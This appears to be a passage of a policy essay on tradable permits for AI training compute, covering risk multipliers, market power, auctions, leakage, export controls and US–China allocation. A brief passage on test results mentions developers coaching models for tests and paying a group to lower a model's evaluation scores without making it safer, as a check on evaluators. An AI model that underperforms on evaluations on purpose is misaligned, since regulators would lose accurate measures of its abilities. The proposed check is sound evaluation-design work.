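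This is an argument for a few fixed weights based on facts an inspector can confirm. A regulator might use a higher weight for models trained on the genomes of human viruses, and a lower one for developers that pass a security inspection. Such weights would miss many differences between models, but developers couldn't change their weights by coaching a model for a test. Behn and colleagues similarly think simpler and more transparent rules would work better for banks.

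### What would justify trading on test results

Finer multipliers would need a much better record than evaluators have now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", so evaluators don't yet have settled rules like those EU verifiers follow.

A regulator could start building the record by calculating multipliers for a few years without charging for them. Several teams would evaluate each model separately, using their own tools. If their multipliers were usually within 5 per cent of the average, the uncertainty on a $100 million bill would be about $5 million either way, which would probably be tolerable in a market. A year later another team, with newer tools and ten times the budget, would test the same models again. If that team regularly found abilities that the original teams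 had missed, the multipliers would be too low to use.

Developers would have little reason to manipulate a multiplier that cost them nothing, so the trial would also need people with a reason to cheat. The organisers could pay a group to lower a model's test results without making the model any safer, and see how often the evaluators noticed.

The multipliers would also have to predict harm. A model with a multiplier of 2 should cause about four times as much harm per FLOP of training as a model with a multiplier of 0.5. Regulators could check this for common crimes such as fraud and hacking if companies and police recorded which models criminals had used. The check would be similar to comparing a bank's forecasts of loan defaults with the actual defaults, but it would take years of data, and models would change in the meantime.

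Waiting would never provide enough cases of rare catastrophes. A capability limit suits these risks better than a price because it needs less precision. Evaluators only have to decide whether a model is clearly below the limit, and they can treat doubtful cases as above it. Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours was too wide for a regulator to calculate a fair price, but the regulator could still have concluded that the model was below a limit of 100 hours on those tasks and might be above a limit of 20.

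## Few buyers, hoarding and relocation

Only 47 firms bid in the EU's carbon auctions in 2025, and ten of them bought almost 90 per cent of the allowances. ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) nevertheless found no significant problem with the market's integrity. Firms that didn't need allowances for their own emissions, many of them banks, bought 77 per cent of those on sale. They mostly serve the owners of more than 10,000 installations, who can buy from them at any time. On an average day, 917 firms and funds held carbon futures or similar contracts.

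A market in training permits would have few final users as well as few bidders. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| | H100-equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

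Competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The sum here is about 2,200, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million) and include inference.

A permit for all AI computing would have more buyers, because the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The benefit would be smaller if chip owners had to hold the permits. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

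Rivals trade with each other when it is profitable. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The record of small pollution markets is mixed. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes a scheme for Wisconsin's Fox River in the early 1980s that produced a single documented trade. In the US sulphur dioxide market, four firms received 43 per cent of the early allowances, but two studies found no sign that they manipulated the price.

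### How a large firm moves the price

The two-firm example in the first section assumed that both firms accepted the market price. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analyzed the case where one firm is large enough to change the price. The large firm decides how many permits to sell or buy, and the price then settles at the marginal cost of the many small firms on the other side.

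Suppose firm A is the large firm, and many small firms together have firm B's costs. Each side starts with 70 allowances. If A sells x of them, the small firms cut 30 − x units, so the price is 3(30 − x). Selling one more allowance lowers the price of all the others A sells, so A stops when the extra revenue equals the cost of cutting one more unit itself:

90 − 6x = 30 + x

A therefore sells 8.6 allowances instead of 15, and the price rises from 45 to 64. A's net cost falls from 337.50 to about 193, while the total cost of the cuts rises. If A instead starts with too few allowances, it keeps the price down by buying fewer than it should.

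| A's allowances at the start | A's trade | Price | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sells 8.6 | 64 | 1,433 |
| 55 | None | 45 | 1,350 |
| 40 | Buys 8.6 | 26 | 1,433 |

Hahn found that the large firm's market power disappears only if it starts with exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market, which is 55 here. The initial allocation therefore affects the cost when there is a dominant firm. To set that allocation correctly, the regulator would have to know the firms' costs, and trading was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

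Banking permits protects sellers from a large buyer. If sellers expect the buyer to need more permits later, they can keep theirs until it pays a fair price. In one of Montero's examples, a large firm raises total costs by 28 per cent if it starts with all the banked permits, but by only 7 per cent if it starts with none. AI permits would have to expire or shrink as algorithms improved, so a large developer could hold prices down more easily than a large power company can.

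Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, finds that the ten largest electricity companies held more allowances than they needed during the EU system's trial period, in a pattern that fits price manipulation and that neither speculation nor caution can explain. Such companies could gain from high allowance prices because these raised electricity prices, while governments gave the companies most of their allowances free. The finding contradicts Montero's 2009 claim that market power had never been an issue in the EU system.

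### Permits bought and left unused

A firm may also buy permits to keep them from a competitor. Misiolek and Elder analysed this strategy in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (1989). Suppose a developer with no serious competitor earns $10 billion a year. If a rival trained a similar model, the first developer would earn $5 billion and the rival $3 billion. The rival would pay at most $3 billion for the permits it needs, but the first developer would pay up to $5 billion to keep the rival from getting them. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the same argument about patents in 1982.

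If five established developers instead shared the loss equally, each would lose $1 billion. None would spend $3 billion to keep the newcomer out, though each would hope that another did. Exclusion is therefore a greater danger if one developer pulls far ahead.

Montero doubts that the motive to exclude rivals changes permit trading much in practice. A firm powerful enough to exclude rivals also tends to restrict its own output, which leaves it with spare permits to sell. In his numerical example, this restriction and the small firms' own adjustments exactly cancel the motive's effect on trading.

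Unused permits reduce the total amount of training, so a regulator concerned only with that total might not mind hoarding. But hoarding would certainly matter to a regulator worried about a single company controlling the most capable models.

### Rules for a small market

California and the north-eastern US states limit most bidders to a quarter of the carbon allowances in an auction. If an AI regulator did the same with 20 permits, each for a run of Grok 4's size, no company could buy more than five. The limit would have to cover permits that one company held for another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic rents its chips mainly from Amazon and Google. If cloud companies held the permits for their customers, Google would control how much Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals, could train.

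Frequent auctions make hoarding harder, because a firm has to keep outbidding everyone else. The EU held 213 auctions in 2025, averaging 2.8 million allowances each. Twenty AI permits a year, sold monthly, would come to fewer than two per auction. The regulator could sell smaller units of 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that needed 50 for one run might end up with 30. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a combinatorial auction that would avoid this. Bidders make offers for whole packages, and a computer finds the combination of offers worth the most. Permits that expired after a year or so would also be expensive to hoard.

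With very few bidders, the price can collapse even when permits are scarce. Suppose two developers each want 12 of the 20 permits and value them at $500 million each, and the highest losing bid sets the price. If each bids $500 million for ten permits and nothing for the other two, they get ten each for almost nothing. Neither gains by trying to win an eleventh, since that would raise the price of all its permits to $500 million. The auctioneer can limit the drop in price by setting a floor.

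Montero proposes an auction that refunds part of each bidder's payment, so that each bidder pays only the cost its purchase imposes on the others. This makes honest bidding the best strategy. He simulated such an auction for five polluters on Chile's Bio-Bio River. A uniform pollution standard would cost them $11.7 million a year, compared with $6.2 million under the auction, including $2.5 million for permits. So a market with five buyers can work, at least in simulation, if the regulator designs the auction for it.

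The regulator could also reserve some permits for newcomers and researchers. Five per cent of a cap of 10^28 FLOP would be enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's or 50 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would have to forbid resale of these permits, because otherwise a university could earn more by selling them to a large developer than by using them.

### The price of a chip-hour

Companies already buy and sell compute, but the prices are hard to see. Salmon writes that a customer typically describes what it needs and a supplier quotes a price. Chips differ in speed and memory, and an hour on a single chip is worth less than an hour on a chip linked to thousands of others. Financial exchanges are now trying to standardise the product. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated exchanges have announced compute futures, including CME Group on 12 May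 2026. A futures contract sets a price now for a later date, so a developer could use one to protect itself against rising rental prices. Gupta thinks the rules for these markets haven't kept up with the products.

A regulator could use futures prices to see how scarce traders expect chips to be, but not to work out what a permit is worth. A power company pays for both coal and the right to emit carbon dioxide, and the two prices can move in opposite directions. If a permit for a training run of Grok 4's size cost $500 million, it would add about $1.20 to the $2 rent for each H100-hour. If developers were willing to pay $3.20 in total and the rent rose to $2.60, the permit price would halve to $0.60 per H100-hour, even with the same cap. Such a rise is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that rents rose about 30 per cent during 2026. But if rents rose because developers wanted to train more,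 both prices could rise together.

Permits under a loose cap are worth nothing no matter how much chips cost, so a high price for compute futures isn't evidence that a permit market would work.

### Why cement mostly stayed in Europe

Carbon leakage can happen even if no factory moves abroad, because foreign competitors may take European firms' customers. In a 2014 review of simulations, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that, on average, 14 per cent of the emissions saved by a climate policy were offset by increases elsewhere. A charge on imports reduced this to 6 per cent.

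Studies of actual outcomes have found less leakage. A 2019 study of trade in European manufactured goods by Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the carbon market had shifted production abroad. But it covered years when allowances were cheap and industry got most of them free, so it is weak evidence of what would happen at a price of €75 with no free allowances.

The import charge that is gradually replacing free allowances is called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Importers pay the EU carbon price on the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad and an allowance for the free allocation that European plants still receive. Take imported cement that caused 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, with the earlier benchmark of 0.7:

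charge in 2026 = (0.8 − 0.7 × 0.975) × €75 = €8.80 per tonne

The European plant with the same emissions pays the same amount. Once free allocation ends, both will pay €60. CBAM doesn't help European firms that export to countries without a carbon price. A foreign producer can also send its cleanest cement to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

### A model crosses the border by cable

Training is easier to move abroad than cement production because the engineers can stay where they are and the finished model can be sent home electronically. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 800 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 11 minutes.

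*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and finds that construction speed matters most. A one-year delay costs an American site $543 million over its life, while moderate tariffs on servers cost it $172 million. If such a site held 100,000 H100-equivalents and used them only for training, permits at $1.20 an hour would cost about $1 billion a year, so six months of permits would cost about as much as a year's delay. A developer that moved to the United Arab Emirates might not face a delay, since projects take about 22 months there and 24 in the United States.

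A government could respond by requiring permits from its own companies wherever they train. This would work fairly well for the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters, but badly for the EU, which hosts less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute.

The closest equivalent of CBAM would require a foreign developer to surrender permits before selling access to its model. The EU's AI Act sets a legal precedent, since it already applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. But a model can serve every country at once, unlike a tonne of cement, so if each market demanded permits for the full training run, the developer would pay for the same run many times. If each market instead charged in proportion to sales, a developer with a $500 million permit bill and a fifth of its revenue in Europe would owe Europe $100 million. The regulator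 would also need a figure for compute used abroad. CBAM uses high default values when importers lack verified data, and an AI charge could do the same.

Such a charge would protect domestic developers from cheaper foreign competitors, but it would cover only models that are sold, missing free downloads and, like a token tax, models that a company kept for its own research. A developer could also offer Europeans a small model and keep its largest one elsewhere, much like the cement producer. Someone can still use a model that isn't sold in Europe to help attack a European hospital.

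### Stopping chips instead

The United States has relied on export controls to limit AI in China because chips have to cross borders physically. These controls restrict what a particular country can buy, but they set no price, allow no trading, and don't limit how much other countries can build.

Export controls have had a visible effect on China's supply of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and has partly made up for this with stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of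 Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese production. It estimates that China's main advanced chipmaker could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) a year if it made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible, because processors without enough fast memory are of limited use.

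Chinese companies can get round the controls by smuggling finished chips or, often legally, by renting compute in other countries. The US government can also loosen the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make at home until at least 2028. A permit scheme that depended on export controls would also face pressure from chip companies that want to sell.

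### Dividing a cap between two rivals

If China joined a scheme, the two governments would have to agree on each country's share. The obvious rules give very different results:

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 80% |
| AI compute owned at the end of 2025 | 93% | 7% |
| Plan A's figures for 2040 | 64% | 36% |

The second row counts only the five largest American owners, so it slightly understates the American share.

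China could argue that every person has an equal claim to permits, as developing countries have argued in climate negotiations. It could add that dividing permits by current chip stocks would reward the United States for its export controls. The United States would reply that an equal share per person would force it to shut down most of its data centres or buy permits from China. Their interests would be reversed for robots, because China has several times as many industrial robots. A deal covering both might be easier to reach than one on chips alone, since each side could give way on one of them.

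The choice of allocation rule also affects what governments report. Each country gains by hiding chips if permit shares depend on population, whereas a rule based on present stock rewards declaring every chip, even smuggled ones, or inventing some. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate. A stock rule would also lead countries to rush to add chips before the counting date.

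In the carbon market, companies can correct a bad division of permits by buying and selling them. This may not work between rival countries. Suppose an American company would pay $10,000 for a permit to build one chip, and a Chinese company that holds one values it at $6,000. Both would gain from a sale at $8,000. But if the Chinese government thinks each extra American chip does China $5,000 of harm, it won't allow a sale below $11,000, which is more than the American company would pay. Montero points out that governments can act like one large firm by taxing permit exports, so Hahn's problem returns even if each country has many companies.

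### Whether a small coalition is enough

Supporters of controlling compute reply that China's agreement may be unnecessary. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes has between six and 59 manufacturers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could refuse to supply chips, memory or machinery to any country outside the scheme, which would give countries a reason to join.

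This would probably stop a European or Gulf country from offering a refuge for unlicensed training. The argument is less convincing for China, because Huawei's 4 per cent is a share of a very large total. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s. Running at a third of full speed for a year, those chips could perform about 9×10^27 FLOP, nearly the whole of the 10^28 FLOP cap in the earlier example. Chinese companies will use many of them to serve customers, and Huawei's software uses them less efficiently. But a coalition that held itself to such a cap would give China a chance to catch up. Belfield also says his argument would weaken if better algorithms or training across many sites reduced the need for large clusters.

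Analysts could test this claim every year by adding up the compute available outside the coalition from local production, smuggling and foreign rentals, and dividing the total by the proposed cap. If the result were 5 per cent, the coalition could manage without China for some time, but at 90 per cent it would need China's agreement or a much looser cap.

The coalition's unity needs a separate test. Its members have already refused some sales to China, a strategic rival, but a cap would require them to refuse friendly customers too. The United Arab Emirates would be a good test case because it has money, energy and fast construction. If it stayed outside the scheme, coalition members would have to turn down its orders while their own companies lobbied to fill them.
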